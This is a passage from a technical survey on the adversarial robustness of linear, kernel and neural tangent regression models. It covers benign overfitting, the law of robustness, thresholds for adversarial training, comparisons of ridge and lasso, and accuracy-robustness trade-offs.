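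Hao and Zhang add that if either the variances or the true coefficients fall quickly, one can get an accurate and robust fit by keeping only the leading directions. They consider this unnatural in practice because the eigenvalues of Σ are usually unknown. If the variances drop sharply, however, one can find the cutoff from the training inputs, whereas a smooth spectrum has no clear cutoff. In the worked example, the largest sample variance is about 1.01 and all the others lie between 0.009 and 0.011.

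### The law of robustness

Hao and Zhang present their result as refuting the hope, raised by earlier work, that larger models are more robust. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* that a two-layer network needs about one neuron per training example to fit noisy labels smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which for a linear predictor is the length of the weight vector.

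Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general version. Scale the inputs to a typical length of 1, and consider a class of functions with P adjustable parameters of moderate size. If the label noise has variance σ² and a function in the class has a training error of σ² − Δ, then with high probability, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}} .$$

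The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about $L/\sqrt d$ of its average on nearly all inputs. A function fixed in advance therefore varies too little to fit the noise in n labels, except with probability about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A class with P parameters contains roughly $\exp(P)$ distinguishable functions, so one of them can fit the noise only if P is at least about $nd/L^2$. Equivalently, L must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/P}$.

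A linear predictor has one parameter per input, so P = d and the dimension cancels. An exact fit, with Δ = σ², then needs a length of order $\sigma\sqrt n$ however many inputs there are. Bubeck and colleagues calculated that a minimum-norm fit to random ±1 labels has length at most $\sqrt{2n}$ when d is sufficiently larger than n, so it has the smallest order of length that the law allows. The tail of the worked example has the same behaviour. Rescaling the inputs so that their tails have length 1 turns the stored noise's length, $\sigma\sqrt{n/T}$, into $\sigma\sqrt n$. (The comparison works for the tail alone, since one direction of much larger variance makes the isoperimetry constant useless.)

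The law is therefore compatible with Hao and Zhang's theorems. Bubeck and Sellke prove that many parameters are necessary for a smooth fit to noisy data, but not that they are sufficient. Extra inputs give a linear predictor more parameters but don't let it fit the noise more smoothly.

Nonlinear models can use extra parameters differently. For inputs on a sphere of radius 1, Bubeck and colleagues give each training example its own neuron:

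$$f(x) = \sum_i 10\,y_i\,\max(x_i^\top x - 0.9,\;0).$$

Each neuron responds only near its own example. In high dimensions, the examples are far apart, so at most one neuron is active at a time and the Lipschitz constant is 10 for any number of examples. In the linear fit, all the memorized residuals affect the prediction everywhere, and the adversary can combine their effects.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with earlier experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, in a discussion they call highly speculative. If the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, a robust network should need one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to about 90 percent at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at three million. Bubeck and Sellke also note that the law applies only when training error is below the noise level,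 so stopping training at that level avoids it. The ridge fit in the worked example benefits similarly, because its tail reproduces only a tenth of each residual.

Several extensions relax the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any bounded inputs and obtains the weaker bound $\sqrt{n/P}$. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for piecewise-linear neurons, without limiting the size of the weights. Shmalo also observes that linear interpolation rules out any general lower bound above order $\sqrt n$ once $d$ is at least about $n$. *Does Order Matter* (2026) investigates how smoothness relates to accuracy under attack on fresh data, which Bubeck and Sellke left open.

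Peng and Yang prove a lower bound on the worst-case risk that covers all interpolators of a smooth function, because results about one interpolator leave open whether another would be robust. The bound also covers fits that miss each target by up to some tolerance. For these fits, only label errors larger than the tolerance add to the risk, so a loose enough fit recovers the best possible rate. The network with one neuron per example largely avoids the added risk, because its training points are so far apart that few lie within the adversary's reach.

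### Robust classifiers that fit wrong labels

A result with the opposite emphasis comes from Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*. The task is to tell two classes apart, with labels y = ±1 and inputs

$$x = y\mu + \xi ,$$

where the entries of ξ are independent noise of roughly unit variance. A small share η of the training labels is wrong. Gradient descent trains a linear classifier on attacked inputs until it classifies every training example as labelled, wrong labels included.

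Chen and colleagues prove that under a Euclidean attack of size ε, the error rate on fresh data with the same label noise is eventually at most

$$\eta + \exp\!\left(-C'\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - 4\varepsilon\lVert\mu\rVert}{(C''+\varepsilon)\sqrt d} - \varepsilon\right)^{2}\right)$$

for constants C′ and C″. If the length of μ grows faster than $d^{1/4}$ but no faster than $d^{1/2}$, the second term vanishes and only the unavoidable errors on wrong labels remain. The theorem requires η to be below a fixed constant, ε to be smaller than the margin between the classes, and d to be at least a constant multiple of both $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ and $n^2\log n$. In simulations with 50 training examples and 10 percent wrong labels, the error under attack fell steadily to 10 percent as d grew when $\lVert\mu\rVert$ was $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$. When it was $d^{0.2}$, the error fell at first and then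 rose.

Hao and Zhang's result differs from that of Chen and colleagues because of how the noise compares with T/n. Chen and colleagues' inputs have a total variance of about d, and d is larger than n², so T/n is larger than n, and no amount of noise in ±1 labels could satisfy Hao and Zhang's condition. Hao and Zhang attribute the difference to low noise, and *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also compares the two results and describes Hao and Zhang's as one for non-negligible noise. But the share of wrong labels need not shrink in Chen and colleagues' theorem.

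When T/n is this large, the built-in penalty is many times the variance along μ, so a minimum-norm fit keeps only a small share of the signal. This would make a regression's predictions far too small, but a classifier's decisions don't change when all its scores shrink by the same factor.

With 50 training examples, 10 percent of them mislabeled, $d = 10^6$ input dimensions and $\lVert\mu\rVert = d^{0.3} \approx 63$, a minimum-norm fit to the ±1 labels gives typical fresh inputs a score of about ±0.13 instead of ±1. These scores are poor estimates of the labels, but their standard deviation within a class is only 0.007, and an attack with ε = 0.1 shifts them by 0.0007, so almost none change sign. This calculation uses an ordinary fit, so the robustness does not depend on training with attacked inputs.

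## Fitting to worst-case perturbed inputs

Ridge regression and early stopping make a predictor less sensitive by keeping its weights short, without reference to any particular attack. Adversarial training builds the attack into the fit. It chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error after an adversary has moved every training input as harmfully as the budget allows. For a linear predictor the worst move has the closed form given in the introduction, so the objective is

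$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i - x_i^\top w| + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert\big)^2 .$$

This function is convex in $w$. The absolute residual and the length are both convex, so their sum is too. The sum is never negative, so squaring it preserves convexity, as does averaging over examples. Any local minimum is therefore a global one, and standard solvers can find it.

### One training example

Suppose the training set has a single input $x$ with target 1. The best weight vector is a multiple of $x$, because any component orthogonal to $x$ adds length without changing the prediction. If the prediction is $p$, between 0 and 1, the weights have length $p/\lVert x\rVert$, and the quantity to minimize is

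$$(1-p) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert x\rVert}\,p .$$

This is a straight line in $p$. If ε is less than the length of the input, the line slopes down and the best choice is $p = 1$, which interpolates. If ε is greater, the line slopes up and the best choice is $p = 0$. Ridge regression on the same example gives $p = \lVert x\rVert^2/(\lVert x\rVert^2+\lambda)$, which changes smoothly with λ. For an input of length 2, raising ε from 1.9 to 2.1 lowers the prediction from 1 to 0, while raising λ from $1.9^2$ to $2.1^2$ lowers it only from 0.53 to 0.48.

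### The threshold for interpolation

With more examples than one, there is still a positive budget below which adversarial training interpolates, provided the training inputs are linearly independent. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* proves that the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat w_0$ is a solution exactly when ε is at most

$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n\,\max_i|\hat\alpha_i|}, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{(XX^\top)^{-1}y}{\lVert\hat w_0\rVert}.$$

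The number $\hat\alpha_i$ is the rate at which the interpolator's norm $\lVert\hat w_0\rVert$ changes as the $i$-th target changes. Suppose the fit misses target $i$ by a small $t$ in the direction that shrinks the weights. To first order, the residual adds $2\varepsilon\lVert\hat w_0\rVert\,t/n$ to the objective, and the smaller weights subtract $2\varepsilon^2\lVert\hat w_0\rVert\,|\hat\alpha_i|\,t$. Missing the target lowers the objective only if $\varepsilon|\hat\alpha_i|$ exceeds $1/n$, so the threshold for $\varepsilon$ depends on the single example with the largest $|\hat\alpha_i|$.

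The threshold does not depend on the scale of the targets and is proportional to the scale of the inputs. It is at least $\sqrt{\hat s_{\min}/n}$, where $\hat s_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero sample variance, so it can be tiny when the sample has a low-variance direction.

In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, an earlier version of this work, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) gave a simpler condition, that training interpolates whenever ε is below the smallest nonzero entry of $X$. This fails for two nearly identical inputs, $(1, 1, 1)$ with target 1 and $(1, 1, 1.01)$ with target −1. The smallest entry is 1, so the condition implies interpolation at ε = 0.5. But interpolation needs a weight of −200 on the third coordinate, and the interpolator's objective at this ε is about 15,000, compared with 1 for the zero predictor. The correct threshold here is about 0.004.

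Many uncorrelated inputs raise the threshold. If their variance is 1 and d is much larger than n, then $XX^\top$ is close to $d$ times the identity, and

$$\bar\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac dn}\;\frac{\text{typical size of a target}}{\text{size of the largest target}} .$$

With 100 examples, 10,000 features and Gaussian targets, the threshold is about 3.6, or 3.6 percent of a typical input's length. Adversarial training against any smaller attack gives the same weights as ordinary training, if ordinary training finds the minimum-norm fit.

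### Small budgets and noisy targets

When ε is below the threshold, adversarial training fits label noise exactly. In the worked example of benign overfitting, which has 1,000 training examples, the largest fitted residual is about 3.4 standard deviations. This puts the threshold near 0.03, so training at ε = 0.02 returns the interpolator. Its worst-case risk at that ε, excluding label noise, is 0.0065, compared with 0.0032 for ridge regression with λ = 0.01 and 0.0004 for the true weights.

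The weights are optimal for attacked training inputs but not for attacked fresh inputs. The interpolator has no residuals on the training set, so its loss there comes only from the attack term, while its loss on fresh inputs also depends on its residuals.

A high threshold guarantees a small weight norm, since $\lVert\hat w_0\rVert$ is at most the average absolute target divided by $\bar\varepsilon$. But a small norm may mean that the fit has learned little. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, study adversarial training with a fixed Euclidean perturbation budget as $d/n$ goes to infinity. The training loss goes to zero, while the worst-case risk approaches that of a predictor that always predicts zero. If only a few true weights are nonzero, adding a penalty on the sum of absolute weights makes the fit approach the best predictor.

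### Ridge, lasso and adversarial training compared

The lasso is least squares with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which sets many weights exactly to zero. That sum also measures vulnerability to an adversary who can change every input feature by up to ε, so training against such an adversary resembles the lasso. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole change, training resembles ridge regression.

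Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on the ten original measurements in the diabetes records mentioned earlier, plotting each coefficient as the budget or penalty varied. The lasso and adversarial training against changes to every input gave very similar plots, both with many coefficients at zero. The ridge coefficients decayed slowly toward zero, while those from Euclidean adversarial training all dropped to zero at a budget of about 0.3.

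A special case explains both the resemblance and the collapse. Suppose that all targets are positive, the inputs have mean zero, and every prediction is smaller than its target. The residuals are then all positive and average to the mean target $\bar y$, so the objective becomes

$$\frac1n\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + 2\varepsilon\,\bar y\,\lVert w\rVert + \varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives the ridge solution with penalty

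$$\lambda = \varepsilon^2 + \frac{\varepsilon\,\bar y}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Euclidean adversarial training passes through the same weight vectors as ridge regression, but its weights reach zero at a finite budget ε, whereas ridge weights reach zero only in the limit of an infinite penalty. The difference arises because the equivalent ridge penalty grows as the adversarially trained weights shrink, which shrinks them further. For any attack norm, the zero vector is a solution exactly when ε is at least $\lVert X^\top y\rVert$, measured in that norm, divided by the sum of the absolute targets.

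In simulations with 60 examples and 200 uncorrelated inputs, the training error of ridge regression and the lasso approached zero gradually as the penalty fell, whereas with adversarial training it dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold. Training with the same budget as the test attack did not always give the lowest error under that attack.

The same paper includes an experiment predicting a trait of wheat plants from their genes. With 1,000 genetic inputs, the lasso and adversarial training against changes to every input, both tuned for test error, were clearly more accurate than the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights. As the number of inputs grew, all three became about equally accurate.

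### The best predictor for a known distribution

With unlimited data, adversarial training minimizes the worst-case risk itself. For Gaussian inputs and noise, the closed form mentioned in the introduction is

$$R_\varepsilon(w) = R(w) + \varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert^2 + 2k\,\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert\sqrt{R(w)}, \qquad k = \sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80 .$$

Half its gradient is

$$\Big(1 + \frac{k\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{R(w)}}\Big)\Sigma(w-w^*) + \Big(\varepsilon^2 + \frac{k\varepsilon\sqrt{R(w)}}{\lVert w\rVert}\Big)w .$$

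Setting this to zero along each principal direction gives

$$w_i = \frac{s_i}{s_i+c}\,w_i^*, \qquad c = \varepsilon^2\,\frac{a+k}{a(1+ka)}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{R(w)}} .$$

The best predictor under Euclidean attack therefore has the ridge form, with the largest fractional shrinkage along the directions of lowest variance. The constant c depends on the solution through a, the ratio of the adversary's largest shift to the root of the standard risk, so one generally has to solve for c numerically. It equals ε² when a = 1 and is larger when a < 1.

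Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, prove this for noiseless targets. In that case the true weights are optimal up to the limit that Scetbon and Dohmatob also found. With label noise that range disappears, since $R(w)$ is then positive everywhere and c is positive for every positive ε. Some shrinkage always helps, because the residuals from label noise make every attack more costly. The best predictor is zero once ε reaches

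$$\frac{\lVert\Sigma w^*\rVert}{k\sqrt{w^{*\top}\Sigma w^* + \sigma^2}} .$$

For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and true weights of length 1, this limit is 1.25 without noise and 0.89 with noise variance 1.

The best predictor depends on Σ, which a finite sample does not determine exactly. Xing and colleagues prove that no method can avoid some estimation error, even with noiseless targets, and that extra inputs without targets reduce this error. They propose estimating $w^*$ and Σ separately and then applying the shrinkage formula.

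They tested this method with 200 examples, 300 correlated inputs and ten nonzero true weights. At a budget of 1 and with Σ known, the worst-case risk was 0.99 when the method started from a lasso estimate and 2.71 when it started from least squares. The lowest possible risk was 0.78, and the zero predictor's was 1.89. With Σ estimated from the sample, the risk was 1.14 starting from lasso and 1.58 starting from least squares. A good first estimate of the true weights therefore matters even when the shrinkage rule is correct.

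### When low-variance directions carry signal

Shrinkage raises the standard risk only a little if the target does not depend on low-variance directions. Suppose two directions have variances 1 and 0.01 and true coefficients 1 and 0, the noise variance is 0.1 and the budget is 0.2. The predictor with the lowest worst-case risk then has c = 0.065. Compared with no shrinkage, it lowers the worst-case risk from 0.241 to 0.235 and raises the standard risk from 0.100 to 0.104.

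Now let the second true coefficient be 5, so that the low-variance direction accounts for a fifth of the signal's variance.

| Predictor | Coefficient, variance 1 | Coefficient, variance 0.01 | Standard risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| Ridge form with c = ε² = 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Best under attack, c = 0.099 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
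| High-variance direction only | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

The best predictor keeps only 9 percent of the second coefficient, which belongs to the low-variance direction, and its standard risk is three times that of the true weights. No linear predictor can both keep the signal in that direction and resist the attack, because ordinary inputs vary by only 0.1 along it and the adversary can shift them by 0.2. Ignoring that direction entirely would be only slightly worse.

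### Trade-off curves

One can also minimize the worst-case risk at each fixed level of standard risk. Javanmard and colleagues call the resulting trade-off the Pareto-optimal curve. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of equal variance, the predictors on this curve are the scaled-down copies of $w^*$ mentioned earlier. Their main example is equivalent to input variance 1, true weights of length 1, noise variance 1 and a test budget of 0.5. For this example, the formula for the worst-case risk gives these values.

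| Share of the true weights kept | Standard risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 25% | 1.56 | 1.83 |

The optimal curve runs from the first row to the third, and the fourth row is worse in both standard and worst-case risk. Raising the standard risk by 6 percent achieves about four fifths of the possible reduction in worst-case risk, and the remaining fifth requires a further increase in standard risk almost three times as large.

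With finite data, adversarial training produces a separate curve as the training budget varies and the test budget stays fixed. Javanmard and colleagues derive this curve in the limit where n and d grow in proportion, and simulations with 1,000 inputs match it closely. The curve lies above the optimal one and approaches it as the number of examples per input grows. In that limit, each point on the optimal curve corresponds to some training budget.

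When data are scarce, adversarial training can improve both standard and adversarial risk. With fewer examples than inputs, a small or moderate training budget lowers the standard risk, much as a ridge penalty does when labels are noisy. As the budget grows, the standard risk with ten examples per input is almost flat at first and then rises. The double-descent peak is near d = n for small training budgets and moves to a higher ratio of inputs to examples for larger ones.

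These curves start to fall as soon as the budget is positive, although the fit should not change below the interpolation threshold. The two results are compatible because the curves describe the limit of infinitely many examples, where the threshold is zero. At a fixed ratio d/n, the threshold shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, because the largest of n Gaussian targets keeps growing relative to a typical one. Just above the threshold, only the few examples that are hardest to fit have nonzero residuals.

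When the variances are unequal, how much robustness an accurate predictor loses depends on how fast the variances and the true coefficients decay. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, let the $i$-th variance fall as $i^{-\beta}$, with β above 1, and the squared true coefficient as $i^{-\delta}$. If δ is above 1, the true weights have finite length, and their worst-case risk is within a constant factor of the optimum. If δ is 1 or less, their length grows without limit as directions are added, and a robust predictor has to sacrifice accuracy.

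For example, let $s_i = i^{-2}$ and let every true coefficient be 1. Leaving out constants and label noise, a ridge-form predictor with excess standard risk $\tau$ has squared length $1/\tau$ and hence a worst-case risk of about

$$\tau + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\tau} .$$

At ε = 0.01, the lowest worst-case risk is about 0.02, at τ = 0.01. Requiring an excess standard risk of 0.0001 raises the worst-case risk to about 1, comparable to the variance of the whole signal. This trade-off exists even with unlimited noiseless data, whereas Hao and Zhang's trade-off for ridge regression depends on label noise. In Dohmatob and Scetbon's simulations, as n grew, the worst-case risk of least squares approached that of the true weights, which was far from optimal when δ was below 1.

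### Attacks measured in other norms

The ridge form is specific to Euclidean attacks. For a general attack norm, Dohmatob and Scetbon replace the Euclidean length in the ridge objective with the dual norm and minimize

$$(w-w^*)^\top\Sigma(w-w^*) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_*^2 .$$

With λ = ε², the solution's worst-case risk is within a constant factor of the best possible, and for Gaussian data that factor is at most 1.80. This follows from the bounds in the introduction, which show that the objective plus σ² lies between 1/1.80 of the worst-case risk and the worst-case risk itself. In the table with two directions, the solution's worst-case risk was only about 5 percent above the best possible.

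For an adversary who can change every input, the penalty is the square of the sum of absolute weights, which favours dropping small weights. Dohmatob and Scetbon give an example where this matters, with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and true weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/d. The squared weights add up to at most about 1.64, but the absolute weights add up to roughly the logarithm of d.

Suppose there is no label noise and the adversary can change every input feature by a tenth of its standard deviation. With 10,000 features, the true weights have a worst-case risk of 0.96. Keeping only the 20 largest weights lowers it to 0.30. Ordinary ridge regression cannot achieve this reduction, because the features have equal variances and it therefore shrinks all weights by the same factor, which here never improves on the true weights. Gradient descent from zero has the same limitation. With a million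 features, the best uniform shrinkage has a worst-case risk of 1.61, hardly better than the zero predictor's 1.64, while the 20 largest weights still give 0.30.

Most of the sensitivity in this example comes from many small weights that contribute little to accuracy. If the true weights are spread evenly over all inputs, there are no such weights to drop. *A Fundamental Accuracy--Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) finds that, at a constant signal-to-noise ratio, one cannot guarantee robustness when every input can change by more than order $1/\sqrt d$.

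Training against perturbations measured in the wrong norm can also undo the benefit. The Euclidean minimum-norm interpolator solves an adversarial training problem with perturbations bounded in Euclidean norm, but its guarantee against small changes to every input coordinate is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Training against those changes instead yields the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

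### Choosing the penalty without knowing the noise level

Adversarial training does not need the noise level σ, which is rarely known, whereas the usual theory of the lasso sets the penalty in proportion to it. When the adversary's shift is small compared with the residuals, the formula for c gives an equivalent ridge penalty of about $0.80\,\varepsilon\sqrt{R(w)}/\lVert w\rVert$, so noisier targets lead to a larger penalty for the same ε.

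*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* makes this precise for attacks on every input. If $u$ is the vector of label noise in the training set, its accuracy bound holds for any training budget above

$$\frac{3\max_j|(X^\top u)_j|}{\sum_i|u_i|} .$$

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so a budget proportional to $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ works at any noise level. For large n, this budget is above the interpolation threshold, so the fit does not reproduce the noise exactly. The constant is conservative. With 100 examples and 1,000 inputs of variance 1, the budget is about 1.3, so the predictor is trained against changes of more than one standard deviation in every input.

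In practice, one can replace the unknown $u$ with random noise and use a smaller constant. On the wheat data, this was about as accurate as a lasso with a penalty chosen by a full cross-validation search. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) adopts a default budget that, with high probability, sets all weights to zero when the targets are pure noise. If few true weights are nonzero and the inputs are not too strongly correlated, its error bound matches that of a lasso tuned using the true noise level.

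The later paper *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends the default to kernel regression, with a budget proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and compares it with cross-validated kernel ridge regression across noise levels and on smooth and jagged targets. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* studies stochastic gradient descent on adversarially perturbed inputs with a general covariance. At any weight vector, the gradient of the worst-case risk is a multiple of a ridge gradient with penalty c, where c depends only on ε and the ratio of the weight vector's length to the square root of the standard risk. The penalty can therefore change during training, but in the paper's simulations with noiseless targets the ratio converges, so the penalty also converges without being set by hand.

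These defaults allow the penalty to be chosen without knowing σ, but they are designed for accuracy on ordinary inputs. As $n$ grows, a training budget that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ falls far below the budget of an adversary of fixed strength. For robustness, *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* recommends keeping the training budget fixed in proportion to the expected attack, which requires an estimate of ε.

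The rule λ = ε² also needs no estimate of σ, but it assumes the distribution is known. On a finite sample, the penalty must also limit how much noise the predictor fits. In the benign-overfitting example at ε = 0.1, the best penalty was about four times the value given by this rule.

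## Kernel and neural tangent models as linear fits

All the predictors so far multiply the raw inputs by weights. Many nonlinear models are linear fits in another sense. Such a model first turns the input into a fixed list of features $\Phi(x)$, such as products of inputs or waves of different frequencies, and then predicts

$$f(x) = w^\top\Phi(x).$$

Training changes only the weights $w$, so least squares, ridge regression and minimum-norm interpolation work as before, with the feature covariance in place of Σ. The attack differs because the adversary perturbs the input and cannot set the features freely.

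Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the inputs. A small move $\delta$ changes the prediction by about $w^\top J(x)\,\delta$, so an adversary with a small Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$ can change it by at most about $\varepsilon\lVert J(x)^\top w\rVert$. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, measure sensitivity by the length of the gradient $J(x)^\top w$ times the length of the input. This measure depends on both the weights and how fast the features change, and it can differ between inputs.

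For example, suppose a model has one input, $x$, and one feature, $\sin(100x)$, with a weight of 0.1. The weight is small, but the slope of the prediction reaches 10. This slope overstates the effect of larger input changes, because the output always stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

A bound for moves of any size follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\rVert .$$

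A short weight vector thus guarantees low sensitivity only if nearby inputs have nearby features. Whether they do depends on the kernel, $K(x,x') = \Phi(x)^\top\Phi(x')$. Kernel methods compute the fit from $K$ alone, so there can be infinitely many features. For inputs at distance $r$, the Gaussian kernel is $\exp(-r^2/2h^2)$ and the Laplacian kernel is $\exp(-r/h)$, where $h$ is a length scale. For both, the squared distance between the feature vectors is $2-2K$. With $h=1$, moving an input by 0.01 moves its features by 0.01 under the Gaussian kernel and by 0.14 under the Laplacian one. As the move shrinks, the ratio of feature distance to input distance grows without limit under the Laplacian kernel.

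### Networks linearized around their starting weights

Let θ stand for all the weights of a neural network and $\theta_0$ for their random starting values. As long as training moves the weights only slightly,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta-\theta_0)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is the neural tangent model. Its features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training, and its coefficients are the changes in the weights. In very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, each weight moves so little that the approximation stays accurate throughout training, which is called lazy training. Gradient descent on the squared error then finds the minimum-norm fit, the smallest change in the weights that fits the targets.

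Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, examined how smooth the neural tangent features are for a two-layer network of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. In the infinite-width limit, the feature map has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a tangent model with a weight vector of length 1 can be arbitrarily steep. This happens because the derivative of the network's output with respect to a neuron's incoming weights jumps when the neuron switches on or off. If training changes only the last layer, the features don't include these derivatives, and the distance between the features of two inputs is never greater than the distance between the inputs.

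### Noise in the tangent model

Hao and Zhang extend their theorem on benign overfitting to the tangent model of a two-layer ReLU network. The noise variance σ² stays constant, and the true function is a linearized network whose weights lie within a fixed distance of their initial values. Let V be the total variance of the inputs, and let T be the part of V beyond the critical index $k^*$, where the low-variance tail begins.

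| Quantity | Condition as n grows | Hao and Zhang's example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | grows faster than d² | $e^n$ |
| Number of inputs d | grows faster than n and V | n² |
| Total variance V | grows faster than $n^{3/4}$, and $V^2/(nT)\to0$ | about $n^{4/5}$ |
| Spectrum | $k^*/n\to0$ and $n\sum_{i>k^*}s_i^2/V^2\to0$ | one strong direction, the rest of similar low variance |

Under these conditions, the excess standard risk of the fit goes to zero, and its worst-case risk divided by ε² goes to infinity, both in probability. The worst-case risk is at least a constant times

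$$\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\,\frac{nT}{V^2} .$$

When the tail holds most of the variance, this has the same order as the linear result, $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 n/T$.

The formula for the kernel suggests why. Bietti and Mairal give the tangent kernel of this kind of network as $\lVert x\rVert\lVert x'\rVert$ times a function of the cosine $u$ of the angle between the inputs. In high dimension, two different inputs are almost orthogonal, so the function is close to the line $1/\pi + u$. For an input paired with itself, $u=1$ and the function equals 2, while the line gives 1.32. The linear part of the kernel can fit label noise along the low-variance directions, just as a linear model does. The extra 0.68 acts as a built-in ridge penalty proportional to V, which explains why the bound has V² in the denominator where the linear calculation had T². This argument is heuristic, and Hao and Zhang's proof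 uses a different one.

The conditions are far from ordinary practice. With 100 training examples, the example spectrum needs 10,000 input dimensions and has about $10^{43}$ neurons, although the conditions themselves only require the width to grow faster than d², which is 100 million here. By contrast, FashionMNIST, a common dataset of clothing images, has many more examples than input dimensions, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. The rates are also slow. In the example, the lower bound on the worst-case risk doubles only when the training set becomes 32 times as large, and one term in the upper bound on the standard risk halves only when it becomes 256 times as large.

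*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, with features that adapt to the task during training. Such networks often predict better than their initial tangent kernels, according to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025). Hao and Zhang's theorem therefore does not establish what causes adversarial examples in trained networks, although it does show that nonlinear features alone do not remove the vulnerability of a minimum-norm fit.

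Among tangent models, robustness depends on the activation function, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Bombari and colleagues prove that a two-layer tangent model with an even activation, one that gives the same output for $z$ and $-z$, can fit noisy labels and still be robust. With n training examples and N neurons in each half of the network, its sensitivity is at most of order $\sqrt{n/N}$ up to a logarithmic factor, provided that N is at least of order n and at most of order d. This does not contradict Hao and Zhang's result for ReLU, which is not even.

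Bombari and colleagues obtain the opposite result for random features, where the first layer keeps its random weights and training changes only the second layer. If the activation has a nonzero average slope and the labels are noisy, sensitivity grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$, however many features the model has. The theorem requires more features than examples or inputs, and $n$ must be small relative to $d^{3/2}$.

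Both results suggest that the sensitivity comes from the linear part of the activation. An activation with an average slope of zero has no linear part, and an even activation removes the term proportional to $u$ from the tangent kernel, so the model cannot fit noise with a linear function of the inputs. In simulations by Bombari and colleagues, sensitivity kept falling as they added neurons with the activation $z^2$. With the S-shaped function tanh, it levelled off, and in the tangent model it stayed about ten times as high as with $z^2$.

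### Adversarial training with more random features

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, study how the number of random features, N, affects a model trained on attacked inputs. N can vary while the input dimension d stays fixed, unlike the number of weights in a linear model. The inputs are Gaussian and uncorrelated with variance 1, and the target is a linear function with a weight vector of length 1, plus noise of variance σ². The activation is ReLU minus a constant. Attacks can change each input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, in both training and testing.

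They prove that in high dimension the largest error is again $|e|$ plus ε times a length, as for a linear predictor, except that the length is now that of the gradient with respect to the input. This length is almost the same for nearly all inputs. If W holds the random first-layer weights as its rows and $b$ the trained output weights, their formula for its average square reduces approximately to

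$$\tfrac14\lVert W^\top b\rVert^2 + \tfrac14\lVert b\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the squared length of the linear function the model has learned. The second comes from the nonlinear part of the features, which adds sensitivity but cannot help predict a linear target.

Their main theorem gives the exact limit of the worst-case risk as N, n and d grow in proportion, and simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 match it closely. Without an attack, the risk shows double descent and is lowest with infinitely many features. Under attack, with n/d = 3 and noiseless targets, the risk is lowest at a finite number of features larger than n, and adding more raises it. This holds for attack budgets up to 0.5, or up to 0.05 when the targets are noisy (σ² = 0.5).

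When the budget ε is 1 or more, the trained model does worse than the zero predictor for every number of features. Estimation error must account for some of this, because at ε = 1 with noiseless targets, a predictor with each true weight halved would have a worst-case risk of 0.90, below the zero predictor's 1.

Extra features seem less helpful when there are more examples per input dimension. At a budget of 0.1 and with 100 or more examples per dimension, the risk in one of the plotted cases rises over the whole range of N, the number of features. In another, the best model has fewer features than examples once there are at least ten examples per dimension. This makes sense for a linear target, which about d features can represent. With 100 examples per dimension, a model can have enough features while N is still far below n.

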